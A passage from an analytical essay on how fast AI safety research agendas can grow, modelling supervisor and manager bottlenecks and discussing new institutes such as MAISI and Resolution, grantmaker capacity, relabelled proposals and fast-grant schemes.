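Since *g* appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trying values of *g* until the two sides match. With illustrative inputs of *m* = 3 trainees, *T* = 1 year, *p* = 0.2, *D* = 3 years and *q* = 0.05, the number of supervisors grows about 24% a year and doubles every 2.9 years. The table shows how this result changes when one or two inputs change.

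| Change to the inputs | Growth rate | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 2.9 years | 9.6 years |
| Delay *D* halved to 1.5 years | 32% | 2.2 years | 7.2 years |
| Trainees per supervisor *m* doubled to 6 | 36% | 1.9 years | 6.4 years |
| Both of these changes | 51% | 1.4 years | 4.5 years |
| Departures *q* doubled to 10% a year | 21% | 3.2 years | 10.7 years |
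| New trainees per supervisor cut to 1.2 a year | 12% | 5.9 years | 19.5 years |

Even if an agenda trains twice as many people and gets them ready in half the time, its number of supervisors still takes four and a half years to grow tenfold. The equation contains *m* and *p* only as a product, so doubling the number of trainees produces no extra supervisors if each trainee gets so little attention that the share who go on to supervise halves. Training fewer people more thoroughly can produce as many supervisors at lower cost.

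These rates describe steady growth, and a sudden change takes time to affect the number of supervisors. Suppose an agenda with ten supervisors has been growing at 24% a year, and a new grant lets each of them train six people instead of three. After three years it has 21 supervisors, as many as it would have had without the grant, because all the new supervisors started training before the money arrived. After six years it has about 67 instead of 42. A funder who expects transformative AI within three years would get the extra trainees' own research but no extra supervisors.

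Real programmes give a rough check on the inputs. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, reports about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in a MATS group, which is 1.2 fellows per mentor. A mentor who takes part in one group a year would start 1.2 trainees, and one who takes part in all three would start 3.6. The illustrative figure of three is near the top of this range, and the last row of the table shows the bottom. Mentors usually supervise people in their own jobs too, which the MATS ratio leaves out. MATS also says that about 75% of fellows continue for another six to twelve months, so a mentor who starts new trainees in every group may still be supervising the previous ones.

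Nobody has published a good estimate of *p*. The nearest figure is the 10% of MATS alumni who founded an organisation or team, though people can supervise without founding anything, and some founders do not supervise research. A *p* of 20% may be reasonable for a programme as selective as MATS, but it is too high for the average fellowship. If 20% of the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows of 2026 became supervisors, that one intake would add 400 to 500 supervisors to a technical field that had only about 600 people in 2025.

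The number of people in technical AI safety doubled between 2022 and 2025, close to the model's doubling time of 2.9 years. This only weakly supports the model, because its inputs are invented and the field also grew by recruiting people who needed little training. The model leaves out such people, and recruiting them is the main way for an agenda to grow faster.

### Drawing experienced people from other fields

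An agenda can gain supervisors quickly by taking them from other agendas, which are then left with fewer. If ten experienced researchers moved to an agenda that already had ten, and could learn its methods quickly, they would save it one doubling time, which is 2.9 years with the illustrative inputs.

Far more people outside alignment than within it already know how to run research. Suppose the agenda with ten supervisors recruits five of these people a year, and each can supervise after one year. After three years it has about 30 supervisors instead of 21. With a three-year deadline, these recruits would help more than doubling the number of trainees, if they take up little of the existing supervisors' time.

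Redirecting scientists can be expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied how far American biomedical researchers would move from their earlier work when the NIH offered grants for particular topics. He found that even a small change of direction took a substantial amount of money, and concluded that the costs of switching are large. But the targeted grants also attracted more productive scientists, whose extra output might more than repay the cost.

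Myers's results do not apply directly to alignment. The scientists he studied could often keep their posts and laboratories when they took up a new topic. A mathematician who joins an alignment agenda may have to leave a university and a field they have worked in for twenty years, although they have no laboratory to re-equip. People may also move for reasons other than money, such as fear of what advanced AI could do, which would reduce the funding needed to get them to switch.

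MATS has begun to pay for such moves. In August 2026 it opened applications for a 6- to 24-month Residency that pays $155,000 to $285,000, plus up to $25,000 for relocation (MATS 2026). One of its three tracks is for experienced people from neighbouring fields, such as machine-learning professors and senior industry researchers, who need time to build a record in AI safety. It excludes people who are new to research. The Residency takes at most 30 people a year across all three tracks, so it cannot by itself supply an agenda that needs hundreds. If its length reflects how long experienced people need, they could be ready in six months to two years, rather than the three years used in the model. The true delay may be longer, because supervising others in a new field is harder than working independently in it.

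The most ambitious attempt to bring in a whole group of outsiders is the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, first announced that he would join OpenAI's safety team. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes him as saying he was "trying to direct people into AI safety as much as I can". In September he co-founded MAISI with Andrew Critch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley.

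MAISI's hiring targets, as quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten, are 10 to 30 mathematicians in the San Francisco Bay Area by January 2027 and 30 to 100 for September 2027. The upper figures would more than triple the institute in eight months, far faster than any rate in the table. MAISI can plan to grow this quickly because its recruits have spent many years learning to choose problems and work alone.

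Meeting these targets may not require a hundred permanent moves. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, described a plan to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the Bay Area for one semester to learn from the people who build advanced models. More professors are likely to agree to this than to give up their posts. But if those who go home stop working on AI safety, the institute will have to train a new group from the start.

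MAISI's funding also limits it for now. Its first $10 million came from Coefficient Giving. At the pay that MATS offers its residents, thirty people would cost about $5 million to $9 million a year, and a hundred would cost $16 million to $29 million, before offices and computing. Jackson reported in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, an interview with Tsimerman in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, that the institute was still looking for more funders after its launch. Jackson described it as hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields. The first research semester starts in January 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how quickly the recruits become useful.

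How much supervision the recruits will need depends on what they lack. Tsimerman plans to get them "up to speed on existing theories" through seminars, working groups and guest lectures, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. A lecturer can explain a theory to thirty people as quickly as to three, so if experienced mathematicians lack only background knowledge, MAISI can largely avoid the supervision limit. But if they also need a feel for which mathematical questions matter to the safety of real AI systems, somebody may have to correct their choices of problem one person at a time, because a theorem about neural networks can be elegant and correct without helping anyone make a model safe.

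An episode at ARC shows how much background even strong outsiders may need. Mike Winer left a promising career in physics in 2024 to join ARC, which has eight employees. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian retelling of a New York Times article, describes him covering a whiteboard with equations for a few visiting mathematicians from Berkeley and asking whether any of it makes sense. Nobody answers, so he offers to start again with the whole story of what ARC is trying to do. The episode also shows that a physicist who changed fields can end up teaching others about the work, which a supervisor needs to be able to do.

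Other institutions are trying similar routes. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a new non-profit founded by people from cryptography and other fields. It aims to design AI systems with safety properties that people can analyse in advance. Toronto's Fields Institute offers two-year postdoctoral posts in mathematics for AI safety, according to its *Centre for Mathematical AI* page. A postdoc costs less than a professor but is probably further from being able to supervise.

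It is unclear how many mathematicians want to move into alignment research. Understanding AI's reporter spoke to more than twenty at a large conference in July 2026, and many were optimistic about what AI would do for their work, at least in the near future. People who expect AI to make their research more productive have less reason to leave it. Tsimerman expects AI to overtake professional mathematicians very soon, so he has a stronger motive to leave than most of his colleagues.

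A hundred willing mathematicians would help most if the evidence came to favour an agenda whose open problems need definitions and proofs, as much of ARC's work does. AI control depends more on engineering and on tests with real models, so its best recruits from other fields are more likely to be machine-learning and security engineers, whom a funder would have to pay industry salaries.

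## Management, coordination and new organisations

Recruits who can direct their own research still need managers. Managing an agenda takes more work as it grows, and at first that work falls on the few people who already know how the agenda operates.

### What new colleagues cost at first

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, claimed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The people who understand the system have to stop building it to explain it to newcomers, and managers have to divide the work again.

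Suppose 10 newcomers join a group of 20 equally productive researchers. For three months the newcomers produce nothing, and each takes up 30% of a colleague's time, so the group's output falls from 20 researcher-months a month to 17. If the newcomers then match their colleagues and need no more help, output rises to 30. The group has lost nine researcher-months by then, but it now produces ten more a month than it did before the newcomers joined, so it makes up the loss during the fourth month.

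Other assumptions give much longer delays. If ramp-up takes *T* months and uses a share *s* of a colleague's time per newcomer, and each newcomer then adds a fraction *c* of an average researcher's output, the group breaks even after *T* · (1 + *s*/*c*) months.

| Ramp-up time | Colleague's time per newcomer | Output per newcomer afterwards | Months until the group breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
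| 3 months | 30% | 100% | 3.9 |
| 3 months | 30% | 50% | 4.8 |
| 12 months | 30% | 100% | 15.6 |
| 18 months | 50% | 60% | 33 |

Three months may be realistic for an engineer joining a well-documented project, but a mathematician changing fields probably needs longer. If the last row is right and the funder's deadline is three years away, anyone who joins after the first three months reduces the total research the agenda produces by the deadline.

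The formula does not include the number of newcomers because the early loss and the later gain both grow in proportion to it. This proportionality holds only while enough colleagues are free to help. Under the terms in the first row, sixty newcomers would take up the time of 18 of the 20 researchers and leave the group with almost no output for three months.

Brooks called his own rule, that adding people to a late software project makes it later, an outrageous oversimplification, and later research supports that view. Abdel-Hamid (1989), in *The Dynamics of Software Project Staffing*, simulated a NASA software project and found that adding people late always made it more expensive but did not always make it later. Late additions can still help if enough time remains and the work divides easily. An alignment agenda rarely has a fixed list of tasks to finish, so a temporary fall in output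 matters less than it would for a software team about to miss a deadline, unless the agenda's funder expects transformative AI very soon.

### Keeping people informed

Brooks also pointed out that the number of pairs of people who might need to talk grows much faster than the group. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 19,900 for two hundred. If each of the two hundred spent fifteen minutes a week with every colleague, those conversations would take each person about 50 hours a week.

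No large organisation works that way. A hierarchy in which each person has one manager needs only 199 reporting links for two hundred people. If every manager has seven direct reports, it also needs 29 managers, who do less research themselves. Two researchers in different branches may have to pass a question up through three managers and down again, and someone along the way may leave out a detail that matters. This harms research more than routine work because in research nobody can predict which details another team will need.

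Most evidence on how much output teams lose to coordination comes from open-source software, where every change is publicly recorded. In *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) analysed 58 projects with more than 30,000 contributors and found that output per developer fell as teams grew. In *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?*, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) found instead that output rose faster than the number of contributors. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure output. Large open-source projects also attract many people who contribute once and leave, which lowers the average even if nothing is lost to coordination. A research group with paid staff has fewer such people, so we can learn little from these studies about the size of its losses.

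### How fast an organisation can add managers

The economist Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that a firm's existing managers limit how quickly it can grow. They have to plan the expansion, choose new managers and work alongside them until the newcomers can be trusted with decisions. A firm can hire talented managers, but they need time to gain experience working together. Once the new managers have that experience, they can help with the next expansion. Penrose's limit therefore restricts how fast a firm can grow but not how large it can become.

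The example agenda at the start has fifty people and, with seven people per manager, seven managers. At five hundred people it would need 72. If each manager can bring in one more a year without neglecting other work, the number of managers doubles annually and takes nearly three and a half years to reach 72. On the earlier figures, the number of supervisors took more than nine years to grow tenfold. If these guesses are roughly right, management limits growth less than supervision does, partly because a competent manager from another field has less to learn than a new supervisor.

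In economics, the Penrose effect is the prediction that a firm which grows quickly in one period will grow more slowly in the next. *Organic and Acquisitive Growth* (Lockett, Wiklund, Davidsson and colleagues, 2011) tested this on ten years of data from Swedish firms. Firms that had recently grown by hiring did grow more slowly afterwards. Firms that had grown by buying other firms hired faster afterwards, presumably because the purchase brought in managers and unused resources.

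The first result has another possible explanation, because any firm that has just had an unusually good year is likely to have a more ordinary one next. The second result is harder to explain away, and it suggests that an agenda can avoid part of the limit by taking on whole teams that already have leaders.

### Team size and the kind of research

Whether a larger team is better may also depend on what is left to discover. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They scored each one by how later work cited it:

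D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

Here n_i is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, n_j the number that cite both, and n_k the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means later researchers treated the paper as a new starting point, while a score near −1 means they cited it together with the earlier work it built on. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, D is 0.4.

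Disruption fell steadily as teams grew, by about 70 percentiles between teams of one and teams of fifty. Most of the difference remained when Wu, Wang and Evans compared the same person's work in small and large teams, so it does not just reflect different kinds of scientist. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, while large teams built on recent successes and were cited sooner.

If this is right, an agenda whose central question is unsettled should add many small teams with different ideas, and form large teams only when its researchers know what they want to build. That fits the earlier argument that a single leader's vision suits engineering better than open-ended research.

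The measure has serious problems, however. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The Disruption Index Suffers from Citation Inflation*, showed that papers with longer reference lists score lower for reasons unrelated to their originality, because later work is more likely to share at least one reference with them. After adjusting for this, they found that team size had a very small effect, which reversed for teams of eight or more. The number of names on a paper also differs from the size of the organisation, since two hundred employees can easily write papers in groups of three. The evidence gives a funder some reason to keep teams small while an agenda is unsettled, but hardly any to keep the organisation small.

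### Resolution

Resolution, a new non-profit that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving in July 2026, is the clearest current test of rapid growth in alignment. It originally launched as Sequent. Its founders come from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and from Timaeus, a small non-profit that studies how neural networks learn. Geoffrey Irving leads the research. He was previously the institute's chief scientist, and before that he worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

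Resolution wants principled reasons to expect a model that behaves well in training and testing to also behave well in situations nobody can test in advance. Its founders plan to pursue several lines of theory and experiment at once. They accept that all of them could fail, but hope that partial success in one will fill gaps in another. They also plan to rely heavily on AI systems to do research.

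In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, Irving said he hopes Resolution will identify obstacles, show by proof or small experiment which training methods they defeat, and advise AI companies to try the remaining methods. He gave an example from OpenAI, where he had hired Beth Barnes to run debates between people about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes found and fixed several flaws in the rules, but got stuck on one that let a dishonest debater win with a long, complicated argument whose error neither side could locate. Researchers can now describe this problem mathematically but have no good solution. Resolution's founders want theorists and experimenters in the same building so that they can quickly repeat this process of finding and fixing flaws.

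The grant has a $108 million base and a further $52 million that depends on both hiring success and compute needs. The funder therefore holds back about a third of the money until Resolution has shown that it can use the rest, which limits the funder's risk if growth stalls. Resolution did not say publicly what would count as success. The base also includes a small budget for grants to outside researchers. Coefficient Giving is the only funder so far, and Resolution intends to look for more once it has results.

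Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* records two grants to Timaeus in January 2025, totalling $1.557 million. Resolution's grant is about a hundred times as large and exceeds the $100–150 million that the founders initially set out to raise.

Resolution's hiring plans seem to have accelerated. At launch it aimed for 40 to 80 full-time equivalent staff after two years. In July, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised an operations job at an organisation "scaling to 60+ staff in six months". The quote comes from an AI-written summary of the advert, so the figure may be wrong. By early August, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution had merged with Timaeus and found an office, and was approaching 30 staff.

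The research non-profit FAR.AI had just over 25 staff in 2025, about three years after its founding, according to its advert for a *Chief Operating Officer (COO)*. It then expected to double in eighteen months, according to its advert for a *People Operations Generalist*. By comparison, Resolution would have to double in about five months to reach sixty staff by January 2027.

It grew to nearly thirty people so quickly because it brought in people who already worked together. This is growth by acquisition, in the Swedish study's sense, and it largely avoids the early slowdown that Brooks described. But this kind of growth adds few people to the field. Growing from thirty to sixty will probably depend more on people who don't know one another.

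Operations may have been a weak point for Resolution. In August it was looking for a chief operating officer or operational co-founder to work with Irving on hiring priorities, the division of money among research bets and the next round of fundraising. Suitable candidates included people who had grown a non-profit from 20 to 200 staff, which few people in so small a field can have done. Resolution did have some operational experience from the start, because its co-founder Alex Holness-Tofts had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, a £30 million British research programme, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*.

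Resolution has continued to add whole teams. In September, Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he and four other researchers were joining to study the basic theory of minds and decision-making. The five already had a shared tradition and several projects under way. They plan to recruit more experienced people soon and juniors later. Gillen wrote that joining did not mean endorsing Resolution's other work, and that he thought most AI safety research, including his own, was unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence came soon.

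In September, Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* posting invited applications for a group whose agenda was still being developed, with early hires helping to set it. Salaries run from $236,000 to $930,000, and strong researchers typically start at $236,000 or $346,000. Sixty people at $346,000 each would cost about $21 million a year, so salaries alone would take about five years to use up the $108 million base. To spend the grant much faster, Resolution would have to grow well past sixty people or buy a great deal of compute.

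These announcements show that an alignment organisation can raise money and gather people within months, but not yet whether it produces more research than its members would have in their old jobs. Resolution is also weak evidence about the effects of concentrating on one agenda, because it deliberately pursues several.

### Enlarging one organisation or founding several

Resolution's founders chose a single large organisation mainly to keep research areas in contact with each other. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have only about six exchanges. A large organisation can also spread the cost of strong security over many projects, which may matter if developers restrict their best models to well-protected partners. It also gives a donor with hundreds of millions of dollars a single place to send the money.

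Splitting 200 people into ten organisations of twenty reduces the need for coordination, because it cuts the number of possible pairs of colleagues from 19,900 to 1,900. This is a real saving only if the lost conversations were not worth having, and nobody knows beforehand which of them would have led people to combine two half-finished ideas. Groups can still exchange some ideas by publishing openly or sharing an office. FAR.AI, for example, runs a co-working space in Berkeley with 40 members.

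Penrose's limit in its original form also does not apply to new organisations, because no existing managers have to absorb them. But each needs founders and its own arrangements for hiring, accounts and legal compliance. Cryptographers and others are setting up an institute called RESI, and researchers are organising it themselves, which takes time they could spend on research. Ten groups of twenty would need ten founding teams and perhaps ten heads of operations, at a time when one very well-funded group has had to advertise for a head of operations.

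One large organisation is riskier in other ways. If its leaders misjudge a result, all two hundred people may follow them in the wrong direction, and if its only funder loses interest, they may all lose their jobs at once. Resolution tries to limit the first danger with what it calls a federated structure, in which a handful of research directors control their teams' direction, culture and hiring and report to Irving. This keeps teams small under one employer, but the structure may not last if Irving tries to concentrate staff on one agenda. If evidence came to favour one director's agenda, he could move people to it faster than a funder could close one grant and open another, but he would be overriding the autonomy that attracted the other directors.

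While an agenda is still unsettled, several organisations seem better than one, provided there are enough competent founders. Once the work divides into parts that must fit together, one organisation or a few become the better choice. Which option is feasible for a funder depends on who is available to run the organisations.

Large organisations also compete with small ones for the same people. Resolution's founders acknowledged that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams was already limiting how much funders could spend, and that their own recruitment might make it worse. They do not plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, apart from any juniors that teams such as Gillen's take on later. They suggested that the field create postdoc-like posts for younger researchers with their own ideas.

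### The shortage of operations staff and founders

Training in AI safety is mostly for researchers. People who run talent programmes estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will take research fellowships in 2026, while about seven other fellowships will train some 300 people for non-research work. They report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while an advert for a programme manager or chief of staff may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five meet the basic requirements. They had a reason to stress this shortage because they were launching a residency for generalists, but the jobs that Resolution and FAR.AI have been advertising are consistent with their account.

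The shortage seems to be worst at senior level. Senior staff at several organisations, most of them in fieldbuilding and governance, describe plenty of motivated juniors but very few people with years of experience running institutions. Most posts go to people somebody already knows. As a result, organisations sometimes promote researchers into management out of a sense of duty, and at least one has had to correct operational decisions that staff had treated as research questions. The problem is uneven. A small, established research group said a single referral had solved it, and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, has filled its chief operating officer post.

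Money should help more with the shortage of managers and operations staff than with the shortage of research supervisors. Accountants, lawyers and human-resources staff need little knowledge of AI safety, and one organisation found that a senior professional with none became very effective after a few weeks. Hiring managers disagree about whether people who manage research projects need a research background or can learn the context quickly. Leaders who want an agenda to grow tenfold could test this by hiring two or three experienced managers from other fields before they need them.

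Founders are harder to find through job adverts, because their jobs do not exist until they create them. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, on the premise that "top talent is the bottleneck to progress". Coefficient Giving is also recruiting talent scouts, paying for referrals that lead to a successful founder, and holding pitch days and workshops with other organisations. It is looking for "philanthropic founders", entrepreneurs willing to build something useful that markets will not pay for.

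Tailwind starts from problems that nobody is responsible for and looks for people to take them on. It is modelled on safety institutions in other industries, such as aviation's accident investigators and finance's independent auditors. Such a scheme is better at filling gaps across a field than at enlarging a single agenda, although the same scouts could look for people to lead new teams within an agenda if funders asked. It also doesn't give founders experience, so first-time founders have to learn management while building their organisations, and the people best able to teach them are often busy building their own. Holness-Tofts, for example, mentors MATS fellows on founding organisations while helping to run Resolution.

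Widening the search also brings in more people whom funders do not know. A referral bounty can produce hundreds of names in a few weeks, but a grantmaker still has to decide which of those people should receive several million dollars to start their first organisation.

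## Grantmakers and the vetting of projects

A donor can commit $100 million to an agenda in an afternoon, but a grantmaker still has to find people to fund, judge their plans, agree terms and later check what they did. When an agenda has just become the favourite, grantmakers have to do this for many new groups at once.

### From a funder's decision to a project's start

Hazell (2026) described the job in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* after two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team. In passive grantmaking, the grantmaker investigates a proposal that somebody has sent in and writes a recommendation for the senior staff who approve grants. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker identifies a missing project, outlines it and tries to persuade a suitable person to run it. A tenfold expansion would need a lot of active grantmaking, because an agenda's fifty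 existing members are unlikely to propose enough good projects to use ten times their budget.

Grantmakers also change the proposals they receive. They may ask an applicant to enlarge one part of the budget and cut another, hire for a role the plan left out, or accept that the second half of the money depends on agreed milestones. Then they have to convince their own managers, because a project that looks obviously good to a specialist may mean little to a chief executive who runs many other areas. Hazell spent about a third of his time on other work, such as advising grantees.

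Approval is the easiest step to speed up. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. The funder approved its first $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute twelve days after the first conversation. Tsimerman had a Fields Medal, so other mathematicians had already done part of the vetting, although the medal is stronger evidence of his mathematical ability than of his ability to run an institute. With an unknown founder, a grantmaker has to read past work and talk to former colleagues, which is hard to do well in a few days.

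Checking results is the slowest part of vetting, because nobody can judge an experiment before it finishes. A funder can start a project early and hold back some of the money, as Coefficient Giving did with Resolution. Vetting then overlaps with the research, but someone must later decide whether to release the remaining money.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory that the funding platform Manifund last updated on 1 November, shows that waiting times for grant decisions vary widely. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, takes five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000. Coefficient Giving promises decisions within three months on its open call for training programmes and similar work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has long funded, closed its main 2026 round to applications on 22 April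 and published its recommendations on 30 September.

### How much money each grantmaker handles

The bulletin also estimates how much each funder will give in 2026 and how many of its staff work on AI safety. The last two columns below use staff counts from the bulletin's notes that include only the people closest to the grant decisions.

| Funder | Expected 2026 giving | AI safety staff | Giving per staff member | People closest to AI grant decisions | Giving per person |
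|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 75 | $13 million | 43 | $23 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 3 | $83 million | 3 | $83 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | 18 | $11 million | 10 | $20 million |
| SFF | $64 million | 10 | $6 million | 12, part-time | $5 million |

These figures are rough and do not all cover the same thing. Coefficient Giving's 75 includes a share of its operations and communications staff. Longview, which mainly advises large donors, gave its $200 million target on a hiring page that it has since removed. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has named only three people on its AI resilience team and had not published a list of that team's grants by November. SFF's ten employees mostly run the process, while twelve part-time recommenders choose the projects.

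The ratio can also easily mislead for two other funders. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, plans to give up to $100 million, but that covers all its areas, including animal welfare. Astralis, a foundation based in Britain and Sweden, planned to "mobilise" about $100 million in 2026, but its goal of granting $100 million is for 2027.

The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counted about 30 of Coefficient Giving's 70 grant staff as working on AI safety. By November the count was 43 of 119. Total staff had grown only from about 180 to 217, so at least part of the increase in grant staff must come from a change in who counts as grant staff.

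Expected giving by the thirteen funders in the November table totals about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 total of about $570 million. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The totals also include policy work, so technical alignment will get only part of the money.

### The case that grantmakers are the limit

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants, though he spent only twenty minutes on the estimate. At Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw plausibly fundable proposals wait too long or be rejected because nobody had time to examine them. Coefficient Giving paused an open call for AI governance projects partly to free staff for active grantmaking. Hazell also thinks more grantmakers would bring in more money, because donors give more readily when somebody can find and check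 projects for them.

He was encouraging people to become grantmakers and was about to join Astralis, and his experience was mostly in governance. But Coefficient Giving's technical safety team provides similar evidence. It tripled its headcount in about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. By its own estimate, the impact of each dollar stayed about the same. If a shortage of good projects had been limiting its grants, the extra staff should have had to fund worse ones. However, the team made this estimate soon after awarding the grants, and it was evaluating its own choices.

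A sceptic replied to a Coefficient Giving job advert that he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. He could not see why the funder needed so many more specialists when SFF's part-time recommenders move millions of dollars after a month or two of work. One of Coefficient Giving's managers answered that some groups wanted money from other funders, some could spend more but not well enough to meet its standard, and others were waiting for somebody to investigate them. Only the groups waiting for investigation are evidence of a shortage of grantmakers. The manager added that SFF mostly chooses among applications, which takes much less time than creating new projects.

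Grantmakers may be quicker to train than research supervisors. Coefficient Giving has hired several people straight from university who directed large sums within eighteen months, although it can hire only so many before it needs more managers. In September it said staff time was its main limit, yet in mid-October its careers page listed no open roles. It might have filled its posts or run short of people to manage new staff.

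### Plausible projects and relabelled ones

Some people in the field fear that a windfall would destroy funders' ability to tell good projects from merely plausible ones. Under time pressure, funders favour a polished proposal from a familiar kind of organisation over a strange one that might be better. They copy each other because backing a popular project feels safer than making an independent bet. Promising founders spend their days talking to donors, and donors who worry about moving too slowly lower their standards. Nobody has measured these effects in AI safety, but the MATS data suggest that selection is imprecise even without a windfall.

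Concentrating most of the money on one agenda also gives researchers elsewhere a strong reason to relabel their existing work as part of it. A mild version of this incentive already exists. In a call for technical proposals, Open Philanthropy (2025), as Coefficient Giving was then called, listed 21 research areas, starred its favourites, and encouraged applicants who were considering several areas to choose a starred one. That is a sensible way to steer research, but applicants can also learn from it which terms to use in their proposals.

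Suppose reviewers accept 80% of the projects that belong to an agenda and 20% of those merely relabelled to fit it. The figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | Genuine applicants | Relabelled applicants | Projects funded | Genuine share of funded projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before concentration | 40 | 10 | 34 | 94% |
| After concentration | 60 | 240 | 96 | 50% |
| After concentration, with hurried review | 60 | 240 | 126 | 33% |

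In the last row, rushed reviewers accept 70% of genuine projects and 35% of relabelled ones. The number of funded projects has almost quadrupled since before the concentration, but the number of genuine ones has risen only from 32 to 42. A funder who measured progress by counting projects would overestimate how well the expansion had gone.

The agenda's own supervisors are best able to recognise a relabelled project. If each of the 300 proposals takes one supervisor three hours to review, the reviews will take 900 hours in total. Split among ten supervisors, that is more than two weeks of full-time work each, which they would otherwise spend training newcomers.

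Some applicants will really have changed direction, and funders want to encourage them. But the study of NIH grants described earlier found that even small changes of direction took a lot of money. So if a group says it has joined the agenda for an ordinary grant, a grantmaker can reasonably ask which old projects it has stopped and what it will now do differently.

### Ways to spend faster

**Larger grants to proven teams.** A $20 million grant takes more work to investigate than a $2 million one, but probably not ten times as much. Coefficient Giving's public list for its main AI fund shows 189 grants in 2025, averaging $1.7 million. By autumn 2026, it showed 75 grants for that year, averaging $3.2 million, and left out some of the largest, including Resolution's. Coefficient Giving has also committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which pioneered AI control.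 A team with a long record in an agenda doesn't need to relabel its work. But larger grants to proven teams bring in few outsiders, and they work only as long as the teams can hire.

**Delegated budgets.** SFF gives about 40 people roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, from which they can approve grants outside its main rounds. Together they control about $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme began. They can judge people they already know, so the scheme uses knowledge that a central office would take months to collect. SFF's main round, which relies on part-time recommenders, had more trouble. The recommenders recommended $63 million, against an estimate of $14 million to $28 million, and the head of the company that runs the process said this had caused confusion and delayed decisions. SFF later withdrew one published recommendation because of the recipient's public statements.

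**Fast small grants.** The best-known example is Fast Grants, which the economist Tyler Cowen and Stripe's chief executive, Patrick Collison, started in spring 2020 to get money quickly to scientists studying Covid-19. The Audacious Project's *Fast Grants* reproduces an early news report that every decision would take less than 48 hours. Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* later gave a decision time of under 14 days for grants of $10,000 to $500,000, and announced a pause because more qualified scientists had applied than the programme could fund. According to George Mason University's *Making Science Fast*, the programme made about 200 grants, usually within days.

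Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that 64% of the grant recipients who answered a survey said their work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said it sped them up by a few months. The founders collected these self-reports and had no comparison group of rejected applicants. The results still suggest that a quick review can find useful projects. However, the applicants were already working on Covid-19 at universities, which had vetted them and could supervise the work. New groups in a young alignment agenda often have no such employer.

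In the same survey, 78% of scientists said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely. Presumably some of them had proposed what they thought a funder would pay for, and applicants for funding under a favoured alignment agenda would do the same.

Small grants are a good way to find people, but they distribute large sums slowly. In AI safety, BlueDot had made 1,181 of its fastest grants by November, averaging about $3,000 each. It had also made 95 larger grants, averaging about $59,000, to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. These grants totaled $9.15 million, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026.

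A prize pays for finished work, so the funder does not have to predict who will succeed. SFF has offered $5 million to $20 million for starting safety inspections between frontier AI companies, an outcome that judges should be able to recognise. Success in open-ended alignment research is harder to define in advance. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on making AI systems accept correction, instead rewards existing research and had paid $75,000 in such prizes by the end of September. Prizes suit people who can afford to work unpaid until they win.

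**AI-assisted review.** FutureSearch has published AI-made forecasts of what particular grants would achieve at different funding levels. One gives the chance that official documents will cite new work by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Reviewers can check such a forecast only once the outcome is known, and citations are a poor substitute for a judgement of the research. AI also makes convincing proposals easier to write, and Project Tailwind already filters out submissions that appear AI-generated.

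### Whether technical research still lacks money

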